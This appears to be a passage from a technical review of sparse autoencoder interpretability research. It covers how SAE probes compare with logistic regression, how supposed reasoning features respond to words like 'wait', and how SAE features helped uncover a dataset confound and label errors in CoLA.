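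When many methods are compared, one will often do best by chance. One study therefore simulated an analyst who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the analyst's test results. With plenty of balanced data, the analyst picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not improve average performance when there were few examples or when one class was rare. In separate comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did worse on average when some training labels were wrong, and often generalised less well to altered texts, such as translations.

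An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes that combined features from every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage on 60 tasks, where such probes beat ordinary probes that used only the last token 19.6% of the time. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens, so much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

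These results count against using SAEs to build better detectors, at least with the SAEs available then. They are less direct evidence about whether the features match the network's concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might help a probe only slightly. A probe on SAE features also loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, while an ordinary probe can use the whole activation.

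### "Reasoning" features that follow words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the sparse autoencoder features directly. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing written reasoning with other text. But written reasoning also contains more words such as "wait" and "let", so the comparison will also select features that respond to these words.

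Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Suppose all the directions are perpendicular and of length 1. In an activation for a reasoning text, the word "wait" contributes 1 along one direction, and the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 others, so both parts have length 1. The values of fᵢ that minimise the SAE loss are these contributions reduced by λ/2, with any contribution smaller than λ/2 set to zero. With λ = 0.4, the value for the word is 0.8 and the values for the reasoning are all zero. Ma and colleagues prove that, when the reasoning part varies randomly, the amount that remains falls exponentially with the number of directions it is spread over.

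This is a simplified model with a fixed dictionary, and the paper offers it only as motivation. It assumes that the word has its own direction and that reasoning has no direction common to all reasoning texts. If a network did have such a shared direction, the argument would not rule out an SAE finding it.

Their experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from general web text. For each feature, they then inserted into the web text a few of the words or short phrases that most activated it. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

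That range includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues counted each feature's strongest result over several ways of inserting the words, which makes chance findings more likely. In the 14 combinations from their three main models, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect (an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations). The test shows that the words are enough to activate these features, but the features may also respond to other things.

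For each feature that the words did not activate, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what the feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. After up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

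The standard behind the result of 0 out of 248 was very strict. Gemini could keep trying until it had three counterexamples of each kind, so a feature that usually tracks reasoning might still have failed because of a few texts. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast. Reasoning might be spread over many features, or a feature might respond to both reasoning and certain words.

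They also amplified three of the features in Gemma-3-12B and reported minimal changes or a loss of accuracy. For one feature, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the edit may simply have disrupted the model's answers. The drop is weak evidence about whether the feature represents reasoning.

### Finding what nobody had labelled

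The case for SAEs is stronger when they are used to form hypotheses. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. When they checked the texts, ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The feature had led them to a confound that nobody had labelled and that any probe on the last token could have learned.

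Another feature, which responded to ungrammatical text, led them to errors in CoLA, a widely used set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many sentences that the feature flagged but CoLA labelled grammatical did look ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority classification differed from the CoLA label for 25% of them. On the sentences where the two differed, the single feature matched the majority more often than an ordinary probe did. This comparison favours the feature, because the probe was trained on the original labels, which were probably wrong for those sentences. The feature and the probe were about equally accurate across all the test sentences.

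Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could have made both discoveries with logistic regression. On 2.8 million tokens of other text, the probe for ChatGPT's writing also responded most to punctuation. SAEs were therefore not necessary, but in both cases an SAE feature first prompted the researchers to look. An ordinary probe combines all its clues into one score, while an SAE separates them into features that an analyst can inspect one at a time. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite studies in which SAE features helped researchers remove bias from a classifier and find unwanted features in a model of human preferences. A wrong description of a feature does less harm in uses like these, because the analyst then checks it against the texts or by changing the model.
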